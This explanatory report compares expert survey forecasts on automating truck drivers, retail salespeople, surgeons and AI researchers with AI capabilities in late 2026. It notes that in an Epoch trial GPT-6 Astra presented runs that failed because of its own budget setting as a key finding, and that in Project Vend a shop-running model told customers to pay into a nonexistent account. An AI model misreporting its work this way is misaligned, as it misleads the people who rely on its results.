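# Researchers' forecasts of when four jobs could be automated, set against AI at the end of 2026

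## What the surveys asked and which dates came out

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks machine learning researchers when they expect machines to gain various abilities. AI Impacts and its collaborators ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. In one block of questions, respondents estimate when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a retail salesperson, a surgeon and an AI researcher, and then when machines could do every job.

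The 2016 respondents gave probabilities for the next ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026, so some of their forecasts can now be checked. The 2022 respondents answered a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and language models became a mass product. Any comparison of either group's answers with the AI of late 2026 has to start with the wording of the questions, because seemingly trivial changes in wording moved the dates by decades.

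### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey from spring 2016. The group contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the previous year at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at the same two conferences and received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial, between 12 June and 3 August 2022. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group contacted researchers who had published in six venues, offered them $50 to take part, and received 2,778 responses (15%) in October 2023.

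Far fewer people answered the job questions than took the surveys, because each respondent saw only a random part of the survey. The question about all jobs, which came at the end of the same block, got 97 responses in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023. The 2016 dates for truck drivers and surgeons are therefore based on answers from roughly a hundred people.

The wider pool surveyed in 2023 probably doesn't explain why the dates moved that year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the two later surveys, compared authors from the two original venues with authors from the four new ones. For each of the four occupations, the two groups' dates differed by less than half a year.

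A more serious worry is that the respondents know machine learning, but not necessarily trucks, shops or operating theatres. The 2016 team partly addressed this by citing a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Roboticists in that survey gave a median date of 2065 for machines that outperform people at everything, close to the 2057 from the team's own respondents. But the comparison covers only one very general question, and the team conceded that groups of experts might still differ on other topics. That matters here because three of the four jobs involve physical work.

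### What "fully automatable" means

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defined an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". It asked respondents to consider present-day occupations and to ignore any aspect of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member. It also asked them to judge whether automation would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

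*Unaided* means that the machine can do the job without a person's help. A truck that drives itself on the motorway but needs a remote operator in difficult situations does not qualify, and neither does a surgical robot controlled by a surgeon.

Performance that only equals a worker's does not count as *better*. The wording does not specify whether that worker is average or excellent, and respondents may well have interpreted this differently.

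The phrase *more cheaply* makes the machine's cost part of the test. A self-driving truck that costs ten times a driver's wage doesn't pass, however well it drives. An occupation can also become automatable just because hardware prices fall.

The word *it* refers to the whole occupation, so an occupation is not fully automatable if machines can do only nine tenths of the work, however well. Truck drivers, for example, also inspect their vehicles and secure loads, and shop staff also restock shelves and deal with returns.

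The clause about feasibility, by contrast, makes the test easier to pass because it excludes law, unions, customers' habits and the age of the existing truck fleet. An occupation can be fully automatable while everyone in it still has a job, so the outcome is hard to verify. If cheaper and safer machines had replaced most drivers, that would show the job was automatable, but it could be automatable even if they hadn't. For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts used a more concrete standard, that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system within a year if it chose to. The definition for occupations has no such time limit.

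### Two ways of asking, and one curve

AI Impacts asked the timing questions in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that the job was fully automatable to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated the chance that the job would be fully automatable within 10, 20 and 50 years.

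For a respondent with a settled view the choice should not matter. Such a person has, in effect, a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each future date, and the two framings pick out different points on it. Everyone supplies three points. The survey teams then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$:

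$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability that the job becomes automatable within $t$ years, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1.

Take someone who answers 5, 10 and 20 years for the three probabilities. (These happen to be the median answers for truck drivers in 2016.) A gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 3.74 years comes close. With shape 3 the formula reduces to

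$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-x}\left(1 + x + \tfrac{x^2}{2}\right), \qquad x = t/3.74$$

and the curve reaches 10% at 4.1 years, 50% at 10.0 years and 90% at 19.9 years. The first of these misses the stated 5 years by almost a year. With three answers and only two adjustable numbers, some misfit is normal.

The aggregate forecast is the average of all these individual curves, with both framings included, and the date usually quoted is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. That year can differ from the average of the respondents' own 50% dates. If one respondent's curve crosses 50% at 10 years and another's, with the same shape, at 100 years, their average date is 55 years away. But their average curve crosses 50% after about 26 years, because by then the first curve is near 100% and the second is still near 0%.

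In 2023 the team entered answers of "never" as 100 million years, and found that the exact figure made no difference to the results. In 2022 it had used the largest number that any other respondent gave.

The published dates are either medians or aggregates. A median is the middle answer to one question in one framing. An aggregate date comes from the averaged curves, and respondents with very long timelines can pull it well past the median.

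### The forecasts for the four jobs

The 2016 figures are the fullest. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians for both framings, and the 2018 paper by Grace and colleagues gives aggregate dates. For the job of AI researcher, the 2018 paper also gives aggregate figures by the region where respondents took their first degree: 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America.

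The survey teams published the later occupation results as charts. *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023), by the data company HolonIQ, gives some of the 2022 numbers in text. It wrongly presents them as shares of jobs that machines will take over, but respondents gave probabilities. It also doesn't specify whether the numbers are medians or means, so they are good enough only for a rough comparison.

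The 2023 dates in the table are inferences. Grace and colleagues charted all the milestones in order of their 50% dates, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the preprint of the same paper, gave the number of years for several of them. On the chart, truck driver is between two tasks that were both forecast to take 12 years, which puts it near 2035. Retail salesperson comes just before those two tasks. Surgeon and AI researcher both come after the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, which was forecast to take 27 years.

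| Occupation | 2016: median years until a 10 / 50 / 90% chance | 2016: median chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | 2016: aggregate 50% date | 2022: chance within 50 years (approximate; median or mean not stated) | 2023: aggregate 50% date (approximate, from chart order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50 / 75 / 95% | 2027 | 90% | about 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 5 / 13.5 / 20 | 30 / 60 / 91.5% | 2031 | 80% | between 2031 and about 2035 |
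| Surgeon | 10 / 30 / 50 | 5 / 20 / 50% | 2053 | about 50% | after 2053 |
| AI researcher | 25 / 50 / 100 | 0 / 1 / 10% | 2096 to 2140, by region | chart only | after surgeon, before 2116 |

Between 2016 and the two later surveys, the forecast dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon moved later, and the date for AI researcher moved earlier. HolonIQ's rough figures fit this for the first two jobs. The chance of automation within 50 years fell from 95% in 2016 to about 90% in 2022 for truck drivers, and from 91.5% to about 80% for retail salespeople.

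Then, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, all four aggregate dates moved earlier. Grace and colleagues also ran a statistical test on this shift, using only the fixed-probabilities answers and trimming the most extreme ones at both ends. The results differ sharply by job:

| Occupation | How much earlier the 50% answer was in 2023 than in 2022 (difference in trimmed means) | 95% confidence interval |
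|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |

For truck drivers, the earlier aggregate date must come from the fixed-years half of the sample or from the extreme answers, so it is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. For AI researchers, the change is large and hard to attribute to chance. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and could plausibly have shifted views about research more than views about trucks. The surveys can't confirm this because nobody asked respondents why their answers differed from those of the year before.

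### How far the wording moves the dates

The 2016 forecasts for the job of AI researcher show most clearly how the wording of a question affected the answers. Respondents were randomly assigned one of two logically equivalent questions. The median answer was 50 years when the question asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of automation, but 10% when it asked for the chance of automation within 50 years.

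The size of the disagreement depends on the job. For truck drivers, both framings give a 50% chance at ten years, but at 20 years the fixed-years framing gives 75% and the other gives 90%. For surgeons, the chance reaches 50% after 50 years in the fixed-years framing and after 30 in the other. Fixed-years answers are later in nearly every comparison, and the gap is widest for the events that respondents think most remote. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. That is reasonable, but it makes the aggregate date for AI researchers a compromise between two quite different answers.

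An even larger gap appears between two descriptions of what is nearly the same event. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which every *occupation* is fully automatable. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over, so HLMI should not come before FAOL. The aggregate forecasts put it first by a wide margin in all three surveys:

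| Survey | HLMI, aggregate 50% date | FAOL, aggregate 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2016 the median forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 50% chance that the AI researcher's job would be fully automatable within 50, although HLMI presumably covers AI research. Different random groups answered the two sets of questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But chance alone is a poor explanation for a gap this large appearing three times.

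The survey teams say they do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those who answered about jobs may have allowed for wars or collapses. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents expected science to stall for most of a century. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Just before answering about FAOL, respondents considered four specific jobs and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about concrete cases may have made full automation seem further off.

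Grace and colleagues add two more explanations in the preprint. Respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may forecast adoption despite the instruction. The first explanation seems hard to reconcile with the jobs that respondents in 2023 said would be among the last to go. Their most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. People who thought physical work was the hardest to automate would be unlikely to name programmers and mathematicians most often. The adoption explanation is harder to test, and it would make every job date later.

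The dates for the four occupations come from the same block of questions as FAOL, so whatever makes that block's dates late probably affects them too. The 2023 respondents expected a machine to be able to take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper fit for a leading machine learning conference in 19 years, or around 2042. But they expected the AI researcher's job to become fully automatable later than the surgeon's, and so after 2053. Some of that difference is justified, since a researcher's job includes more than writing papers, but the data don't show how much.

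A quoted date therefore means little without the question behind it. In the same survey, in the same month, experts expected machines to outdo us at everything by 2047 and full automation in 2116. The dates also depend on who is asked. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia put the automation of retail sales 10 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 20 years away. The order of the jobs is much more consistent. Truck driver and retail salesperson come first, then surgeon, then AI researcher, in both framings and in every region in 2016, and again in the 2023 aggregate.

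### How to score the answers

Forecasts in the form of probabilities are never simply right or wrong, unless they are 0% or 100%. A standard way to grade them is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

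The ten-year answers in the fixed-years framing can be used directly in this formula. In 2016 their medians were 50% for truck driver, 30% for retail salesperson, 5% for surgeon and 0% for AI researcher. The truck-driver forecast adds 0.25 to the sum whether or not the job became fully automatable in time. The retail forecast adds 0.09 if the job did not and 0.49 if it did. The AI-researcher forecast adds 0 if the job did not and 1 if it did, the largest difference of the four.

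Respondents completed the 2016 survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so the ten-year period for its forecasts ended between the same dates in 2026. The ten-year period ends between 12 June and 3 August 2032 for the 2022 survey, and in October 2033 for the 2023 survey.

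## Truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon: three jobs with physical work

Driverless trucks were already carrying paid freight in Texas when the 2016 survey's ten-year period ended in June 2026. Whether that makes truck driving "fully automatable" depends on how much of the job those trucks do, and at what cost. The same question applies to retail sales and surgery, where much less has been automated so far.

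### Truck driver

In 2016, the median respondent gave truck driving a 50% chance of being fully automatable within ten years, and the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2027.

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that makes a self-driving system for heavy trucks, began commercial runs without a driver in May 2025. On its second-quarter earnings call, Aurora (2026) reported nearly 440,000 driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, with every load on time and no collision that it attributed to its system. Its driverless fleet had reached only ten trucks in December 2025, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and the company then cut the fleet back while it prepared new hardware. By late July 2026 Aurora had 25 trucks operating and was aiming for 200 by the end of the year. Its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 5.3 million commercial miles by the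 end of April, about 7% of them driverless and the rest with a person at the wheel.

Nearly all of the 440,000 "driverless" miles had someone aboard. A couple of weeks after the 2025 launch, Paccar, which made the trucks Aurora was using, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Trucking Dive attributes the request to Paccar's concern about prototype parts. Aurora didn't launch a fleet with nobody behind the wheel until July 2026, using International trucks that it had bought itself. Because the observers weren't there to drive, the miles are fair evidence about the software, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when part of a truck fails with nobody aboard.

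Aurora's remote staff can also send advice when a truck's software can't confidently determine how to proceed, though they don't steer the truck. Under a strict reading of *unaided*, this would count as help. Neither the mileage nor the collision record shows how often the trucks need it.

#### Where the trucks can go

Aurora (2026) reported in a July press release that it had ten driverless routes, all in the Sun Belt in the southern United States. Most are long motorway runs, such as Fort Worth to Phoenix and the 400 miles from Dallas to Laredo. Aurora validated the Laredo route for driverless use within six weeks of its first supervised runs there, which suggests that adding another motorway in the same region no longer takes much work.

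Weather and roadworks have been harder. Aurora announced on its *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that it had validated driverless operation in several kinds of bad weather. But in May 2026 it was still waiting for its next software release to cover more severe rain and the full range of complex roadworks on its routes. Snow and ice, which a driver in Minnesota faces for months every year, are rare on those routes.

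Aurora's trucks do only a small part of their driving on city streets. In Houston they drive seven miles to and from the motorway. Aurora is now extending its runs from its own terminals to customers' sites, and in West Texas its trucks carry sand between a depot in Midland and a mining site in Monahans. Many customers, though, plan to divide the job between driverless trucks and human drivers. The president of McLane, a distributor that supplies restaurants, said its own drivers would stay focused on the "critical last mile".

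Drivers also have work to do when the truck isn't moving. In Aurora's pilots, truck-stop staff refuel the truck, and the system steers it to and from the pumps. Weigh-station procedures were still in supervised tests in July 2026. When a truck breaks down, US rules require the driver to set out warning triangles on the road, which a truck with no one in it can't do. In October the federal trucking regulator granted a five-year exemption that lets qualifying autonomous trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). A drivers' association, OOIDA, questioned whether the beacons are safe enough.

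The exemption removes a task from the job without automating it, and under the fuelling arrangement another worker does the task. But the driver's job today still includes fuelling the truck, securing the load and dealing with a blown tyre.

#### Better and cheaper?

Aurora's safety record is clean but short. Going by US federal statistics, large trucks have roughly 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles. Human drivers covering 440,000 miles at that rate would have 0.66 crashes on average, and the chance that they would have none is

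$$e^{-0.66} \approx 0.52$$

Ordinary drivers would match Aurora's record about half the time. The true figure is probably higher, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads and Aurora's count of zero excludes collisions it attributes to others. Fatal crashes are much rarer, with one to two per 100 million truck miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive at least 150 million miles without one before anyone could conclude from the numbers alone that it was safer than people.

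There are good reasons to expect that result eventually. The system doesn't get tired, and Aurora says its new laser sensor has a range of one kilometre, enough for 34 seconds of warning at motorway speed. But the definition is based on performance, which these design features don't establish.

Aurora has not shown that its self-driving truck service is cheaper than using human drivers. In the first quarter of 2026 it took in $1 million and spent six times that, $6 million, on providing the service, though some of that spending went on loads with a human operator aboard. Its operating loss was $244 million. In the second quarter, according to Transport Topics, revenue doubled to $2 million and the loss was $270 million. Most of these losses came from research spending, which a large fleet could spread over many miles, so it would be unfair to count it all against the trucks.

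Aurora's planned prices look more favourable. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports targets of more than $2 a mile for a full freight service and more than $0.85 a mile for a subscription to the driving system alone, where the customer buys and runs the truck. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles, Eyes 200 Trucks*, from Rallies, an investor news feed and therefore a weak source, compares the 85 cents with about a dollar for a human driver. That would save about 15%, if Aurora can cover its costs at that price.

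US rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving in a shift, while the self-driving trucks that Aurora runs for the carrier Werner already average more than 4,000 miles a week, a rate of over 225,000 miles a year. At 85 cents a mile, one such truck would bring in about $190,000 a year. Aurora also expects its second-generation hardware to cost half as much as the first. On these figures, motorway haulage seems quite likely to become cheaper within a few years, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.

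#### Rivals, China and the role of language models

Aurora's rival Kodiak made its early driverless deliveries on private roads in the Texas oilfields, where there is little other traffic. In August 2026, both companies received California's first permits to test heavy autonomous trucks. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks can use roads with limits of 25 mph or less only if those roads are on a direct route (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters union has sued to overturn the rules. This doesn't count against automatability, which doesn't depend on adoption, but it means that evidence about slow, crowded streets will take longer to arrive.

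In China, Pony.ai presented a different design in late 2025, in which a person drives the lead truck of a convoy and up to four driverless trucks follow. This could save most of the wages on a route, but it doesn't meet the *unaided* clause because the lead driver is part of the system.

Language models seem to have contributed little to driverless trucking. Aurora was hauling freight for FedEx between Dallas and Houston in 2021, with safety drivers on board, a year before ChatGPT came out. Its software uses some of the same kinds of neural network as language models, but the advances Aurora reports are in sensors, road validation and bad-weather driving. A 2022 respondent who had foreseen ChatGPT would therefore have had little reason to change the date they gave for truck drivers.

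The standard for automating truck driving has therefore been partly met. Machines can drive trucks on motorways in good conditions with very little help, and may soon do so more cheaply than human drivers. They can't do the whole job, so it did not count as automatable at the ten-year mark in June 2026.

### Retail salesperson

The 2016 respondents gave a median 30% chance of automation within ten years for retail salespeople, with an aggregate date of 2031. Machines have learned the two kinds of work in this job at very different speeds. Salespeople advise customers and persuade them to buy, but they also unpack stock, fetch sizes, refold clothes that people have tried on and notice when someone needs help.

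Language models are already good at some parts of selling, at least online. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments that added generative AI to seven parts of the customer's path to a purchase on a large cross-border shopping platform. The effects on sales ranged from nothing to a gain of 16.3%. One addition was a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, which is close to what a salesperson does. But the experiments compared the AI with the platform's existing service, and a good salesperson standing next to the customer would be harder to beat.

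Running a shop has proved harder for AI than answering customers' questions. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and talked to customers through a messaging system. It started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

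Most of the losses came from poor commercial judgement. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and at one point claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a second agent as manager. The shop expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Much of the improvement came from procedures, such as making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The model was still easy to manipulate. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded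 the model to give goods away, including a PlayStation, and the shop ended more than $1,000 in the red.

These experiments are useful but small, and the customers often tried to break the system, unlike most shoppers. The models have also improved since. A more lasting limitation is that people did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge at the model's request, so the experiments tested AI more as a replacement for a shop's manager than for its salespeople.

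Robots have made some progress on the physical side of shop work. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding unfamiliar clothes for more than two hours without interruption, in a home that was new to it. Language models contributed to this progress, unlike in trucking, because the company builds its robot controllers on models first trained on large amounts of text and images. But folding at a table is easier than tidying a busy shop, where the clothes are on rails, on the floor and in customers' hands.

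In Japan, robots from the Tokyo company Telexistence restock drinks in several hundred convenience stores, working from behind the shelves. *Rest of World* reported in 2025 that workers in Manila monitor the robots and take control in about 4% of cases, for instance when a robot drops a bottle. This is impressive, but the robots are doing a single, repetitive task with uniform objects, and they still need human help.

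Shops may need fewer salespeople if enough customers stay at home and use shopping agents, which search for products and pay for them on a customer's behalf. That would not make the job automatable in the survey's sense, because the agents do the customer's work rather than the salesperson's.

The milestone for retail salesperson has not been met. Software can handle much of the conversation with customers very cheaply, but no system described here could take over a salesperson's shift. Until one can, there is no sound basis for comparing costs.

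### Surgeon

The 2016 respondents expected surgery to take much longer, with a median 5% chance within ten years and an aggregate date of 2053.

Surgical robots are common in hospitals, but most of them are instruments that a surgeon controls. Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed a scale for how much a robot does by itself, which researchers now use widely:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
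|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's movements | Everything else |
| 1 | Steadies or guides an instrument | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts, watches and can stop it |
| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4 | Makes decisions during an operation | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

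Lee and colleagues (2024) applied this scale to 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. They put 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3, with none higher. The robot in the survey question works *unaided*, which corresponds to level 5, far above the robots in hospitals.

Laboratory systems have gone further. In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University published results for SRT-H, a robot that performed one stage of a gallbladder removal. It had to find the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, then clip and cut both. The team tested it on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, and it completed all 17 steps on each without human intervention.

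SRT-H learned by imitating recordings of people operating on similar organs. It has two parts. One processes the camera images and issues a short instruction in words, such as to grip the duct or move the left arm, and the other turns that instruction into movement. When a grip fails, the first part detects the failure and issues a correction. Surgeons can also coach the robot by speaking to it. SRT-H is one of the clearer cases of language-modelling methods spreading to physical work.

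Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A robot that succeeded only 69% of the time would have a 5% chance of such a run, so the result can't rule out a failure rate of almost a third. Human surgeons injure the bile duct in about 0.3 to 0.5% of gallbladder removals, and a robot would need roughly 600 to 1,000 operations without an injury to show that it does better. SRT-H was also slower than a surgeon. It operated on dead tissue, which doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and this removes much of what makes the operation dangerous.

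In an older experiment, Saeidi and colleagues (2022) had their robot, STAR, join two ends of the small intestine in four living pigs by keyhole surgery. Its stitches were more even than those of expert surgeons doing the same task, so it was *better* on a narrow measure. But people prepared the tissue and approved the robot's plan for the stitches, so this was roughly level 3. SRT-H was more independent, but it worked on easier tissue. Neither experiment combined full independence with a living patient or covered an operation from the first incision to the last stitch.

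Operating is only part of a surgeon's job. A surgeon decides whether the patient needs surgery, explains the risks, changes the plan when the anatomy is unexpected and returns to the ward when a fever starts three days later. Language models are probably closest to being able to do the diagnostic part. In a 2025 Microsoft study, a system built on them solved up to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while a group of physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were not allowed to consult colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the gap overstates the system's advantage. The cases also came from reports by doctors who had already examined the patients.

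Complications require a surgeon to use judgment and manual skill together. If an artery starts to bleed, someone has to understand within seconds what has happened and stop the bleeding by hand. Having one system that can reason about the bleeding and another that can place a clip on a prepared vessel does not provide this combined ability, and the gallbladder experiments did not test it.

AI has not met the milestone for surgeons, and is further from it than from the one for retail salespeople. A surgical team still has to stand by during any autonomous procedure on a living patient, so a robot can't yet be cheaper than a surgeon.

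## AI researcher: the job expected to last longest of the four

In 2016 the median respondent gave the job of AI researcher a 0% chance of being fully automatable within ten years and a 1% chance within twenty. Both figures were well below those for surgeons, the job expected to last second longest. The date forecast for AI researchers in 2022 was earlier than the one forecast in 2016, but still later than 2053.

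In practice, AI research is more automated than surgery. AI companies now rely heavily on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. In October 2026 the average researcher at OpenAI had agents running for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But running time measures only activity, and agents are much better at some parts of the job than at others.

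### Writing code and running experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates the share of tasks from the company's researchers that agents finished without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

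OpenAI described an earlier version of the method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). It grouped tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably makes the agents look more successful than they are, because work that depends on judgement is the hardest to mark as a success or a failure. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and presumably avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI cautioned that their choices may have changed since March, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

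Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI's figures don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that many problems in a training run look like earlier ones, whereas serving code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on expensive hardware.

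Agents have already replaced some human help with experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This is only an anecdote, but it doesn't depend on an AI classifier's judgement.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, however, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents that need this help could still be called "interns", but they don't meet the survey's standard of working "unaided".

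OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes this system as working under human supervision, so it could meet the target on time without making the occupation fully automatable.

### Designing experiments, interpreting results and choosing questions

Agents do worse when nobody has defined the task. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

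Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported hand-graded averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

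In one case from the October round, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment badly and then misinterpreted the results. It was running a pilot study of other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful supervisor would catch this, but an AI working unsupervised would have published a false result.

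In the November round, models reused existing ideas in the research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a serious weakness for an unaided system, because it would have to notice by itself when its work wasn't good enough.

The items a model misses may be the hardest ones, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that it is 82% of the way to doing the job. The finding that models failed every task slightly understates their ability, because Epoch had removed a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Some of the remaining tasks, such as graphic design, also have little to do with machine learning research.

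METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). In one of its tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

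People still make most of the decisions about which questions to study. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced between January and August was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about the agents' ability, because a decision takes few words and researchers may prefer to make it themselves. OpenAI's interviews with its staff are more informative. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, staff credited people, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement, though one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

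### Replicating and writing papers

Two of the 2023 survey's narrower questions are easier to compare with experiments. Respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a machine learning paper in 12 years, or around 2035, and to research and write a good one in 19 years.

Replication was still difficult for agents in 2025. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 recent papers from scratch, and the best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On three of the papers, people with graduate training in machine learning earned 41% after 48 hours of work, so full marks would be too high a standard. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could implement new extensions of published research. The best of 12 agents succeeded about 33% of the time, and less than 44% with extra hints written by people.

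These scores are too old to show what agents can do now. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, it would have grown almost twentyfold between June 2025 and November 2026. Replication also suits current training methods, because a program can often check whether the numbers match. The forecast of 2035 therefore looks several years too late.

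It is harder to check whether AI can write a good paper, and the evidence is mixed. In 2025 Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three papers generated by their system, *The AI Scientist-v2*, to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance. But the survey asked about papers good enough for a leading conference, and workshops have a lower bar.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, ran an experiment much closer to the survey question. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days to work. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

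Two rejections alone prove little, because leading machine learning conferences accept only about a quarter of submissions. Two typical papers by people would both be rejected more than half the time ($0.75^2 \approx 0.56$). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the core team is known for its scepticism about rapid self-improvement in AI, and they recruited collaborators who didn't all share that view.

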